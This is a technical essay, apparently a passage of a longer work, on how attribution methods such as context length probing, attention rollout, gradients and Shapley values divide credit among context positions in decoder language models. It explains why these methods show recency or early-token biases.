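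2. Measure how far each of these is from the full-context distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_c = \sum_{w} P_{1023}(w) \log \frac{P_{1023}(w)}{P_c(w)}$$

3. Give the token at distance $c$ the score $\Delta_c = D_{c-1} - D_c$, which is the reduction in divergence when that token enters the context.

Their example is a passage from a Harry Potter novel in which an owl swoops through a dining-room window, and some sentences later a man explains that his wife is "mortally afraid of birds". Suppose that the word after "afraid of" can only be "birds" or "spiders", and that the full context gives them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. When the context starts just after "owl", the probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4, and the divergence is 0.79 bits. When "owl" is included, they become 1/2 each and the divergence falls to 0.19 bits, so "owl" gets a score of 0.60, the size of the drop.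 These numbers are invented, but in GPT-J the words "owl" and "swooped" did produce some of the largest drops.

The scores add up to $D_1$, since $D_{1023}$ is zero and the terms in between cancel. The last token gets no score because even the shortest context contains it. A token's score is negative if adding it moves the prediction away from the full-context one. The method needs no gradients or baseline embedding, and its truncated inputs are fairly natural, because developers usually train language models on chunks of text that begin at arbitrary points. It also needs only one run per token of the document, because a single run over 1,023 tokens gives a prediction at every position, each with a different length of context.

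Cífka and Liutkus applied context length probing to two sizes of GPT-2 and to GPT-J, which has 6.1 billion parameters. Their corpus was eight English documents, 20,672 tokens in all, from fiction, a software manual and the European Parliament. Most of the improvement in loss came from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens, and for most parts of speech the loss of GPT-J levelled off between 16 and 64 tokens. Proper nouns were the hardest words to predict from short contexts, but they became easier than common nouns at 162 tokens and kept improving after that. A name is hard to guess until it has appeared, and after that the model can copy it. Proper nouns also had the highest average scores as context words.

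The average size of the scores fell with distance roughly as a power law. With this kind of decline, distant tokens hold more of the total than a plot suggests. If the scores were exactly proportional to $1/d$ at distance $d$, the token at distance 1 would score a hundred times as much as the one at distance 100, yet the last 32 tokens would hold only 54 per cent of the total and the other 991 would hold 46 per cent. Some of that distant total would be noise, because the average is over absolute values and so even small fluctuations in the probabilities add to it.

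Cífka and Liutkus warn that a high score means a token is important given the words after it, not necessarily in isolation. The nearest words are always added first, so the scores attribute any information they share with more distant words to the nearer ones.

These results support the view that models rely mainly on the last tens or hundreds of tokens, but not an attribution that assigns nearly all the weight to the last two or three words. The loss kept falling as the context grew well beyond eight tokens, and Vakilian and colleagues began their search for the shortest sufficient context at 32. An attribution can therefore be too local even when the model ignores everything beyond the last hundred tokens.

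### Why text favours nearby words

A model trained to predict text will rely on nearby words if nearby words are the most informative. Mutual information measures how informative one thing is about another, as the average reduction in uncertainty about one from knowing the other. Scheibner and colleagues estimated it directly from text, without a language model, for pairs of characters a given distance apart. It was high for close neighbours and fell steeply over the first 5 to 10 characters. A small amount remained over thousands of characters, and in web text it declined with distance $d$ approximately as $d^{-0.12}$, so characters ten times farther apart still shared about three quarters as much information.

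Two characters can be correlated because both depend on the text between them, in which case the nearer text already contains whatever the distant character could add. The slow tail is therefore not evidence that a model needs the distant character. The continued fall in loss is better evidence, because it measures only what distant text adds to the text after it. Even that gain may not come from particular words. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow decline at long contexts to remaining uncertainty about the effective grammar behind the text, which each further sentence reduces a little. If so, much of the benefit of distant context is spread over thousands of tokens, and an accurate attribution would give each one a score near zero.

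Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, prove that a short window can be enough on average even when dependencies are long. Let $I$ be the mutual information between everything before a point in a sequence and everything from that point on, averaged over points. Compare two ideal predictors, both of which know the true probabilities. One sees the entire past and the other sees only the last $\ell$ tokens. Then

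$$\text{average extra loss of the short-window predictor} \le \frac{I}{\ell}$$

If $I$ were 100 nats, a window of 1,000 tokens would cost at most 0.1 nats per token. The proof is short:

1. The extra loss at a token equals the information that this token carries about the text before the window, given the text in the window.
2. Take any $\ell$ consecutive tokens. Together they cannot carry more than $I$ about everything before them (with $I$ taken at that point).
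3. By the chain rule for mutual information, this joint amount is the sum of what each token adds, given the earlier tokens in the block.
4. When the predictor reaches a token in the block, its window covers all the earlier tokens in the block and usually some text before it. So the extra loss at that token is no greater than the amount the token adds.
5. The $\ell$ extra losses therefore sum to at most $I$, and their average is at most $I/\ell$. Averaging over blocks gives the result.

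Intuitively, when a predictor assigns a token low probability because relevant context is outside its window, that token then enters the window and supplies part of the missing information. For example, once a character's name comes up again, the predictor can use that mention instead of the page where the name first appeared.

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) links this theorem to the plateau that Sun and colleagues found. The theorem holds even if dependencies are long or the statistics of the text change, but it requires $I$ to be finite, which is uncertain for language. If the statistics are stable, $I$ is the sum, over all context lengths, of the gap between the best possible loss at that length and its eventual limit. If that gap shrinks as one over the square root of the length, as Wolfgang Hilberg proposed for English, the sum is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. According to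 *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), entropy estimates converge so slowly that it remains open whether the observed scaling would hold for unlimited text. For a document of fixed length, $I$ is always finite, but it may grow with the length, and the window needed to guarantee a given average loss would grow in proportion to $I$.

The theorem is also about what an ideal predictor could achieve with a short window. A transformer that can see the whole text can use all of it, so the theorem explains why a model could rely on nearby words and still predict well, but it doesn't prove that any model relies on them.

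### What an average hides

Suppose distant context lowers the loss by 1 nat on one token in twenty and has no effect on the other nineteen. The mean loss then falls by only 0.05 nats, which would be hard to distinguish from a plateau on a plot of loss against context length. But for the token that benefits, removing the distant context makes the correct word 2.7 times less probable, so an attribution that credits only nearby words is wrong.

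The published averages leave this possibility open. The 4 per cent reduction in perplexity that O'Connor and Andreas measured is an average gain of about 0.04 nats per token, which could mean that every token gained 0.04 nats or that one in 25 gained a full nat. Qiao and colleagues' long-context tokens each gained over 2 nats from text outside the local chunk, so single tokens can gain far more than such an average. Distant text also makes some tokens harder to predict, and an average can hide these losses because gains on other tokens offset them.

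Sun and colleagues give an extreme example from the model whose average loss was flat beyond 2,000 tokens of context. In one novel, the model had to predict the "V" in "Chapter V", with the heading "Chapter IV" 2,300 tokens earlier. When they changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10. If the loss is in nats, the token became over 20,000 times less probable. If one token in 10,000 were like this, the mean loss would change by about 0.001 nats.

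Sharan and colleagues' theorem shows that a predictor with no long-range memory can do well on average, so they too suggest that average error is a poor way to train and evaluate models where distant information matters. They propose testing at selected points or giving more weight to uncommon words. In *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) weighted each training token by comparing the confidence of a long-context model and a short-context model. They found that unequal weights improved performance on long-context tasks.

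For most tokens in ordinary text, a faithful attribution should give little credit to words more than a few hundred tokens back. To check whether a particular prediction is an exception, one can truncate its context and recompute the target score. If the score drops sharply, the distant text mattered and an attribution that gives it no credit is wrong. If the score stays the same, the nearby text is sufficient, but the model may still have used the distant text when it was there. For example, if a name occurs both 20 and 2,000 tokens back, removing the distant occurrence would leave the score unchanged even if the model had used both.

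## Why a decoder's structure favours some positions

Rahimi and colleagues concluded that the recency pattern comes from the architecture, though a model might also learn it from the statistics of text. The architectural part can be studied separately because a decoder's design fixes the routes from each word to the output before training begins. These routes differ by position.

### Routes from a word to the logits

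Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector at the last position is the sum of everything that was ever added there:

$$x_n^L = x_n^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( a_n^l + m_n^l \right)$$

Here $x_n^0$ is the embedding of the last token, and $a_n^l$ and $m_n^l$ are the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward network in layer $l$. Unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so the logit of a word splits into the same parts. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, use this to compute how much each part adds to a logit. They also split each attention output by the position it came from:

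$$a_n^l = \sum_{j=1}^{n} T_{n,j}^l\big(x_j^{l-1}\big)$$

where $T_{n,j}^l$ normalises the vector at position $j$, transforms it and multiplies it by the attention weight (leaving out a constant bias term).

In "The key to the cabinets", the embedding of "cabinets" is a term in the first sum, and it would contribute to the logits of "is" and "are" even if every layer added nothing. The contribution through this direct residual path depends only on the last token, so it could at most reflect which words tend to follow "cabinets".

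The embedding of "key" is not in the sum, so "key" can affect the output only through attention, in one step or several. Attention can carry information from even 1,000 tokens back in one step, whereas in a recurrent network that information has to pass through the steps for every word in between, and gradients can shrink along the way.

The vector at each position mixes several words, so finding each word's contribution takes a further calculation. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the vectors at positions 2 and 3 add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time", and the word "upon" makes up half of the vector at position 2 and a quarter of the vector at position 3. "Upon" therefore contributes $10 \times \tfrac12 + 4 \times \tfrac14 = 6$.

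The direct path also appears in the gradients. Let $u$ be the column of the unembedding matrix for the predicted word. Then

$$\nabla_{x_n^0} f = u + (\text{terms that pass through layers})$$

$$\nabla_{x_j^0} f = (\text{terms with at least one attention step to a later position}), \quad j < n$$

The term $u$ is the same for any text and any number of layers. If no head drew on "key", the gradient for "key" would be zero, but the gradient for "cabinets" would still contain $u$.

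The last token has a second advantage, because the vector at its position determines which positions the attention heads there attend to. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) separates the two ways a change to one vector affects another within a layer: through the content that attention passes on and through the attention weights. An earlier token can change the weights the last position gives it, but only the last position's own vector changes the query, which affects all of those weights at once.

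The last token may still not have the largest gradient, because the terms are vectors, and those that pass through layers may point in the opposite direction to $u$ and cancel it.

### How the direct path can lose weight

The direct term keeps its size while the layers add to the stream. Suppose the last token's embedding has length 1 and a 12-layer model makes 24 updates to it, each as long as the current vector and at right angles to it. Each update then lengthens the vector by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and the final length is $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. Most decoders normalise the final vector before the unembedding, which the formulas above omit. Dividing by the length reduces the direct term to 1/4,096 of its original size. If each update were still at right angles but only a fifth as long as the current vector, the final length would be 1.6 and the direct term would keep 62 per cent of its size.

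The final normalisation shrinks every path's contribution equally, so the direct path's share falls only because the other contributions have grown. Some older transformers normalise after every addition instead, so the same shrinkage happens layer by layer. An update can also point in the opposite direction to the embedding and so remove it from the residual stream.

Normalisation inside the layers can have the opposite effect. In most current models, each layer works on a normalised copy of the stream. When the stream's vector is long, a small change to it barely alters this copy and so has less effect on later layers, which the direct path bypasses. The strength of the direct path in a trained model therefore depends on the size and direction of the updates its layers make to the stream, which must be measured.

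### Three forces in attention rollout

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, analyse this balance with a version of attention rollout. For each layer $t$ they compute

$$R^{(t)} = (1 - w_t)\, I + w_t\, A^{(t)}$$

where $A^{(t)}$ holds the attention weights and $w_t$ is the share of each new vector that comes from attention. As before, the token shares are the last row of the product over all layers. Standard rollout sets $w_t$ to one half in every layer, and setting it to 1 removes the residual path.

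Take three tokens, two layers and uniform causal attention, so that every position attends equally to itself and to all earlier positions:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 \end{pmatrix}$$

With $w = 1$, one layer gives each token a third of the final vector. In the second layer, the last position averages the three vectors from the first layer. The first token makes up all of the first vector, half of the second and a third of the third, so its share is $\tfrac13(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13) = 0.61$. The second token gets 0.28 and the last token 0.11.

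With $w = 0.5$, the last row of $R$ is $(\tfrac16, \tfrac16, \tfrac23)$, because the last position keeps half of its own vector before attention adds anything. After two layers, the last token now has the largest share (0.44), followed by the first (0.32) and the middle one (0.24).

Some position encodings favour recent tokens. ALiBi, used in models such as BLOOM and MPT, lowers each attention score by an amount proportional to the distance between the two tokens. Suppose that adding ALiBi to the example halves the attention weight for every step back, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

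| Attention | $w = 1$: first, middle, last | $w = 0.5$: first, middle, last |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 |
| Halved for each step back | 0.32, 0.35, 0.33 | 0.15, 0.23, 0.62 |

Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that these three effects hold more generally:

- Causal masking pushes rollout towards early tokens. Each additional layer can only increase the share of the first $k$ tokens, for any $k$.
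- Residual connections push it towards recent tokens. Lowering $w_t$ in any layer can only reduce the share of the first $k$ tokens.
- Position encodings that raise the attention scores of recent tokens also push it towards recent tokens.

The proofs assume that later positions never put more attention on the first $k$ tokens than earlier positions do. The first result follows because, after another layer, the last position's share for the first $k$ tokens is an average of the shares at all positions, and no position had a smaller share than the last one. In the averaged attention matrices of the models studied, the assumption failed in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, and then only by tiny amounts. It can fail badly in a single text, for example when a head at one position attends to a particular earlier name.

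The three forces do not always produce a U-shape. In a counterexample from the same paper, the last of three tokens attends almost entirely to the middle one, which ends up with 84 per cent of the total.

The rollout shares for $w = 0.5$ are also proportional to the gradients of a simple network in which each position holds a single number and each layer adds to it the average of all the numbers up to and including that position. After two layers, the derivatives of the last number with respect to the three inputs are 1.28, 0.94 and 1.78, four times the rollout shares. The direct path contributes 1 of the 1.78. Without it, the last token would have 0.78, the smallest of the three.

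### Counting the routes

The push towards early tokens comes from the number of routes. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, count them by treating a route as a choice of position after each layer, where information can stay in place or move forward but never back. From a token $d$ positions before the last, through $L$ layers, there are

$$N = \binom{d + L - 1}{L - 1}$$

routes. With 28 layers, the last token has one route, which is to stay where it is. The token before it has 28, because it can move in any of the 28 layers. A token 100 positions back has about $3 \times 10^{27}$.

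If every step had the same weight, rollout would score each token in proportion to this count, and the scores would grow roughly as the 27th power of distance. But real attention weights vary. They sum to 1 at every position, so a position that attends to many others gives each a small weight. Jin and colleagues therefore use equal weights only as a reference case. A token's rollout score depends on both the number of its routes and their weights, so the last token can still score highest if its single route has enough weight.

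The strength of this effect depends heavily on the assumed $w$. In a 28-layer model with $w = 0.5$, the part of the last token that passes through residual connections alone is $0.5^{28}$, or about 4 parts in a billion. With $w = 0.05$, it is $0.95^{28}$, or 24 per cent. Changing $w$ could therefore move the last token's rollout score from almost nothing to about a quarter of the total in the same model.

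Methods that add up all routes can therefore err towards early words, and Jin and colleagues found in experiments that these methods' scores mostly follow position. They suggest that content mainly travels along a few strong routes, while rollout also counts the huge number of weak ones. So if standard rollout gives little credit to the last few words of a long context, this is weak evidence that the model makes little use of them.

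Gradients also sum over all routes, but the contributions are vectors, which can cancel. If $N$ contributions of similar size point in random directions, the length of their sum grows only as $\sqrt N$. In rollout every contribution is positive, so the total grows as $N$.

### What happens in very deep networks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, studied networks that consist only of causal attention, with no residual connections or feed-forward layers. They proved that, for any text, the share of each position's attention that traces back to the first token approaches 1 as layers are added. The first token can attend only to itself, so it keeps any share it has. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, and if the weight matrices are bounded, every other position gives the first token at least a share $\varepsilon$ of its attention in each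 layer. The share left for all other tokens is therefore multiplied by at most $1 - \varepsilon$ per layer.

Letting each position attend only to a window of recent tokens slows this collapse but does not prevent it, because information from the first token still moves forward from window to window. Adding an ALiBi-style penalty creates a competition between the number of routes and the cost of distance. If the attention weight falls by a factor of $e^{-m}$ per position, the formula from Wu and colleagues has its peak at a distance of about

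$$d^* = \frac{L - 1}{e^m - 1}$$

With 28 layers and $m = 0.8$, the penalty used in the experiments, the peak is 22 positions back, even though each layer on its own favours the nearest tokens. The formula is exact only up to constant factors, so it indicates the trend but not where the peak falls in any real model.

Trained models do not collapse onto the first token, and Herasimchyk and colleagues show how residual connections can prevent this. Under similar boundedness conditions, collapse occurs if and only if the sum of $w_t$ over all layers grows without limit. A constant $w$, however small, still leads to collapse, so residual connections alone are not enough. A real model has a fixed number of layers and therefore a finite sum, so the theorem describes how strongly total mixing favours the first token and does not predict a collapse.

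Chowdhury analyses a decoder before training, when its weights are random. Queries and keys are then unrelated, so attention is nearly uniform. He leaves out normalisation and feed-forward layers, assumes the same $w$ throughout, and derives a score that declines smoothly from the first token onwards, with a separate spike of size $(1 - w)^L$ at the last token. Gradients in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B had this shape, with and without its position encoding, and their ranking by position correlated at 0.99 with the theory. The recency peak in gradients can therefore appear without any training.

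He also reports that the U-shape persists in the trained Qwen2-0.5B. The ratio of its highest to its lowest point rose from about 100 to about 1,000, and the spike at the last token widened to cover the last 10–15 per cent of the context. His measurement suits the untrained network better than the trained one, because he computed the gradient of the sum of all logits. Adding the same amount to every logit changes this sum but leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the prediction can also change while the sum stays the same.

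LayerNorm, the usual form of normalisation, may also contribute to a preference for recent tokens, alongside residual connections and position encodings. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, show that stacked causal attention favours later tokens when combined with LayerNorm. Herasimchyk and colleagues describe this as a result about second-layer attention scores in a simplified high-dimensional model, and say that it also holds with residual connections.

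A short calculation suggests how normalisation could favour nearby positions. Suppose that the token embeddings are orthogonal unit vectors, and that uniform attention has replaced the vector at each position with the average of all embeddings up to that point. The dot product between the averages at position $i$ and any earlier position $j$ is then $1/i$, which is the same for every $j$. But the averages get shorter as they include more tokens. Once normalisation has given them all the same length, the similarity becomes $\sqrt{j/i}$. Position 100 then has a similarity of 0.5 with position 25 and 0.9 with position 81, because the averages at nearby positions contain mostly the same tokens.

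These results may look contradictory, but they come from different assumptions and concern different quantities:

| Study | Attention | Residual path | Normalisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Any, with bounded weight matrices | None | None | First token takes over as depth grows |
| Chowdhury | Uniform, as before training | Same share in every layer | Left out | Early tokens favoured, with a spike at the last token |
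| Herasimchyk and colleagues | Averaged over texts, or from ALiBi's penalties alone | Measured share in each layer | Left out | Broad profiles, often U-shaped |
| Kim and colleagues | Scores in the second layer | With and without | Included | Later tokens favoured |

### Comparison with trained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested their rollout on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and three collections of text, which makes 30 settings. The contexts were 256 tokens long. They estimated $w_t$ from the lengths of the vectors in each layer:

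$$w_t = \frac{\lVert X + U \rVert + \lVert U \rVert - \lVert X \rVert}{2\,\lVert X + U \rVert}$$

where $X$ is the residual stream before the layer's attention update and $U$ is the update. If the update is a tenth as long as the stream and points the same way, $w_t$ is 0.09. If it points the opposite way, $w_t$ is 0.

For the five ALiBi models, they removed all influence of the words on attention, so $A$ contained only the causal mask and the fixed distance penalties. This is impossible with RoPE, the encoding in Qwen and Llama, because RoPE works by rotating the queries and keys and has no effect without them. For the five RoPE models, they instead averaged each position's contribution to the attention output over many texts.

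They compared the rollout with a measured profile, the average gradient norm of the predicted token's probability at each position. They measured the distance between the two profiles as how far, on average, the scores in one would have to move to match the other, expressed as a fraction of the context length.

| Rollout | Mean distance to gradients, 30 settings | Mean distance to blank-out, 10 models |
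|---|---|---|
| Attention only ($w = 1$) | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Fixed share ($w = 0.5$) | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Measured share in each layer | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The first two rollouts were far off because they put most of the score near the first token. The third was the closest in all 30 settings. For Falcon-RW-7B, an ALiBi model, the distance was between 0.02 and 0.05, even though the rollout contained no information about the words.

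Another attribution method could match gradients only because both share the same bias. The paper's appendix addresses this with a blank-out comparison, which erases tokens using a zero embedding and takes the logit of the originally predicted token as the target score. The blank-out and gradient profiles differed by only 0.06 on average, so their broad shape doesn't depend on using gradients. But as with other erasure methods, the blank-out scores may partly reflect the unfamiliar input. Replacing each token with another plausible one would be a better test.

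The result also depends on how one measures $w_t$. A simpler formula, the length of the update divided by the combined lengths of the stream and the update, gave a mean distance of 0.24 on one text collection, compared with 0.10 for the formula above. With 2,048-token contexts, the measured share was still the best of the three, but for two ALiBi models it beat the fixed share by only 0.01 or 0.02.

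Herasimchyk and colleagues found stronger evidence that the residual path causes some of the recency by directly changing the balance between attention and the residual stream. In six of the models, they multiplied all attention outputs by 0.8 or 1.2 and left the residual stream unchanged. The theory predicts that weaker attention shifts influence from the first tokens to the last ones, and that stronger attention does the reverse. All 24 measured changes went in the predicted direction, although four were too small to distinguish from zero. The changes were generally smaller than predicted. In Qwen2.5-7B, reducing attention raised the share of the last 26 positions by 2.2 percentage points, compared with a predicted 5.3. The theory holds the attention weights fixed, whereas later layers in the actual model react to the change.

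The three forces depend partly on training in these tests. The causal mask and ALiBi's penalties are fixed by design, but the sizes of the updates and the attention patterns of the RoPE models result from training. The study therefore shows that a few structural quantities are enough to predict a trained model's average profile, but it does not separate the effects of design from those of training.

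Wu and colleagues varied the training data, using small attention-only networks that had to find the label of a matching item among eight. When the matching item was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks still favoured early items, and deeper networks favoured them more. A two-layer network was best at both ends and worst in the middle only if the matching item was always either first or last in training. In these networks, the U-shape required both a suitable design and suitable data. However, the networks had no residual connections, so this result doesn't rule out that a full decoder's design could produce a U-shape by itself.

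### Is a built-in preference reliance or an artefact?

Local reliance means that a model's output depends mostly on nearby tokens, whatever the cause. Even an untrained decoder relies on the last token if changing that token changes its output most. If the direct path makes a trained model more sensitive to its last word, an attribution that gives the word a high score is faithful. Subtracting the structural preference from the scores as if it were measurement error would therefore be a mistake.

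A preference for certain positions is an estimator artefact when it comes from the simplified network that the method uses in place of the model. The clearest case is rollout with $w$ fixed at one half, which treats every attention update as half of the new vector and favours early tokens much more strongly than the real models do.

Gradient norms fall between these cases. The derivative $u$ from the direct path is a real property of the model, but it describes the response to small changes to the embedding in any direction, including directions in which no actual words differ. Suppose the embeddings of "cabinets", "shelves" and "drawers" differ only in directions at right angles to $u$. The direct path then gives "cabinets" a large gradient, but exchanging it for one of the other words would not change the logit through that path. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity to the position,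 but it would be wrong to interpret this as reliance on the word. Exchanging the words and recording the change in the target score would distinguish the two.

The origin of a preference matters more when someone wants to change it, because further training would have to work against a preference that comes from the design. Chowdhury claims only that standard training did not overcome the structural preference in the models he examined, not that training never could. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave it to future work to connect their influence profiles with failures to retrieve information from the middle of a context.

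Structural theories also describe averages over texts. For an ALiBi model, a rollout that ignores word content gives "The key to the cabinets" the same profile as any other five-token text. A trained head may still carry the grammatical number of "key" directly to the last position and determine the verb's form. An attribution that matches the average profile for its length provides little evidence about how the model handled that sentence. A high score for "key" at a position that usually scores low would be more informative, because structure alone does not explain it.

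## Dependence between words and the division of credit

An attribution method can give all the credit to the most recent word even when it computes its scores exactly and the researcher fully understands the model. This can happen when words repeat the same information or affect the prediction only in combination, because there are then several defensible ways to divide the credit.

### Two words and three models

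Suppose a target score is always 0 or 1 and depends on at most two words, one near the prediction and one far from it. In one model, the score is 1 if either word is present. The words might be two occurrences of a name, either of which is enough for the model to predict the name again. In another model, the score is 1 only if both words are present, as when a prompt begins with a fact and ends with a question about it. In a third, the score depends only on the near word.

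| Method | Either word is enough: near, far | Both words needed: near, far | Only the near word matters: near, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
| Adding words, nearest first | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Adding words, farthest first | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

When either word alone is enough for a score of 1, erasing the near word leaves the score unchanged, so the near word gets 0. The far word gets 0 for the same reason. If both words are removed and the near word is added back first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and the far word adds nothing. If the far word is added back first, it gets all the credit. Shapley values average the two orders, so each word gets ½.

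When the model needs both words, the nearest-first order gives the credit to the far word, because the score rises only when the second word is added. In the prompt example, the fact gets 1 and the question gets 0, although the model could not have answered without the question.

None of these numbers contains an estimation error. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, write the contribution of an input $j$ as

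$$C(j \mid T) = v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T)$$

where $T$ is the set of inputs already present, and note that it depends on the order in which one adds the inputs. All four methods in the table use this quantity, with different choices of $T$. Erasure takes $T$ to be all the other words. The nearest-first order takes only the words after $j$, and Shapley values average over every possible $T$.

In the either-word case, erasure shows no recency pattern because both scores are zero. But erasure can show a strong recency pattern if the near word is slightly more informative. Suppose the log-probability of the correct token is −5 bits with neither word, −2 with only the far word, and −1 whenever the near word is present. Erasing the near word lowers the log-probability by 1 bit and erasing the far word doesn't change it, so the near word gets all the credit. Yet the far word alone recovers 3 of the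 4 bits that the two words provide together. The Shapley values are 2.5 bits for the near word and 1.5 for the far word.

### Repeated information

Attribution methods still commonly estimate erasure scores. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates these scores for all tokens without removing each one in turn. Even with accurate estimates, two interchangeable copies of an important word will both score close to zero. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows the same effect with language-model agents instead of words. When every agent had an identical clone, removing any single agent changed nothing, so credit from one-at-a-time removal fell to zero.

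Shapley values avoid this collapse but do not reveal the duplication. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that two AI models with identical responses both receive positive Shapley credit, even though either could replace the other. Two words with interchangeable effects on a prediction likewise both receive positive credit.

Shapley values can also show a recency pattern that comes only from repetition. If any one of four occurrences of a name is enough for the model to make its prediction, each gets a quarter of the credit. With three of them in the last paragraph and one on the first page, the last paragraph gets 75 per cent. Scoring the three recent occurrences as a single unit gives that unit and the distant occurrence half each, even though the model and the text are the same.

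In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue that repeating a passage should not make it more important. Their method, RISE, scores each part of a prompt by its mutual information with the model's output given the rest of the prompt. They prove that two exact duplicates both score zero. This does not fit well with their illustration, in which two people give the same directions to a café and the first should get the credit. RISE would give neither person credit, because mutual information does not distinguish the first from the second.

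They also claim that adding a redundant passage leaves the scores of the original passages unchanged. This cannot hold when the added passage is a copy, because an instruction's positive score drops to zero when the instruction is duplicated in the prompt. RISE measures what a passage contributes that no other passage does. This is useful for trimming a prompt, but a score of zero is not evidence that the model ignored the passage.

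### Scores from lengthening the context

Context length probing always adds words to the context from nearest to farthest, so its scores measure what a word adds when the model already has the words after it. Cífka and Liutkus likewise interpret the decline of their scores with distance as meaning that faraway tokens are less likely to carry information that shorter contexts lack. A model could show this decline and still rely heavily on the distant words if the nearer ones were missing.

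They also found that long contexts mattered less for larger models than for smaller ones, and suggested that larger models may get more out of short contexts. If so, distant text may be just as informative in itself, but larger models can already get more of that information from nearer words.

When a prediction depends on two words together, scoring the nearest words first can favour the more distant one. In the Harry Potter passage, "owl" received a high score for predicting "birds" when "mortally afraid of" was already in the context. The two probably work together, since "owl" alone gives little reason to expect "birds" next. Nearest-first scoring credits their joint effect to "owl".

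Using the opposite order as a check is difficult with text, because starting from the far end means deleting the words just before the prediction. This leaves a gap where the sentence would normally continue.

### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Shapley values require a value $v(S)$ for every subset of words, but a model cannot run on a text with holes in it. Chen and colleagues describe the two most common solutions, which both fill the holes with random replacements and average the model's output:

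- Marginal Shapley values draw the replacements without regard to the words that remain. In "The key to the ___", the replacement could be any word from the corpus, including "of".
- Conditional Shapley values draw replacements that fit the remaining words, such as "house" or "cabinets".

The two would agree if words were independent. The following example shows how they differ when words are dependent. The model uses only the near word, $f = x_{\text{near}}$. The two inputs are Gaussian variables with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and both equal 1 in the given text.

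| Inputs present | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Near | 1 | 1 |
| Far | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the row for the far word. If one ignores the correlation, knowing $x_{\text{far}}$ does not help predict $x_{\text{near}}$, and the average output is 0. If one accounts for it, the expected value of $x_{\text{near}}$ is 0.8.

The marginal scores are therefore 1 for the near word and 0 for the far word. For the conditional scores, the near word adds 1 if it comes first and $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ if it comes second, which averages to 0.6. The far word adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to 0.4. The formula for linear models in Rozenfeld (2024), *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the same values. As the correlation approaches 1, both conditional scores approach 0.5, even though the model never uses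 the far word.

If the model used only the far word, the conditional scores would be reversed, and the near word would get 0.4 despite having no effect. Conditional attribution can therefore give credit to recent words the model doesn't use, or take credit from recent words it does use. Words close together usually share the most information, so I expect conditional attribution mainly to spread credit from a word to its neighbours.

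### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. Marginal values are "true to the model" because they credit only the inputs the model uses, while conditional values are "true to the data" because they also credit inputs that carry the same information.

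Their experiments support each choice in a different setting. For a model that predicted whether borrowers would default, they changed each applicant's highest-scoring features to average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, since changing a feature that the model doesn't use has no effect. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a model that tends to use only a few genes from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes that the model had left out.

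Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, however the things those inputs describe are related. Setting one input by hand does not change the others, so their replacement values should not depend on it. Rozenfeld adds that the conditional version treats correlation as causation. It averages a calculation in which the near word determines the far word with one in which the far word determines the near word. In the example above, the two calculations give the far word credit of 0 and 0.8. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes using knowledge of the actual causal relations instead, but these are rarely clear for the words of a text.

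The main objection to marginal values is that they depend on the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, tested both marginal and conditional values on a model that detected outliers among points with 20 features. The outliers differed from normal points because their first five features broke the usual correlations, so those five should have ranked highest. Marginal values failed to rank them highest in a quarter of cases with little noise and in two thirds with more noise. Conditional values made far fewer errors.

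Frye and colleagues also retrained an income classifier to hide its dependence on sex. It made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of people, but the marginal score for sex fell to zero. The conditional scores hardly changed, because they depend only on how a model behaves on realistic data. This is useful for checking a classifier for bias, but it is a drawback for finding out whether a language model uses a near or a far word. If the two words always agree, a model that reads only one and a model that reads only the other get identical conditional scores.

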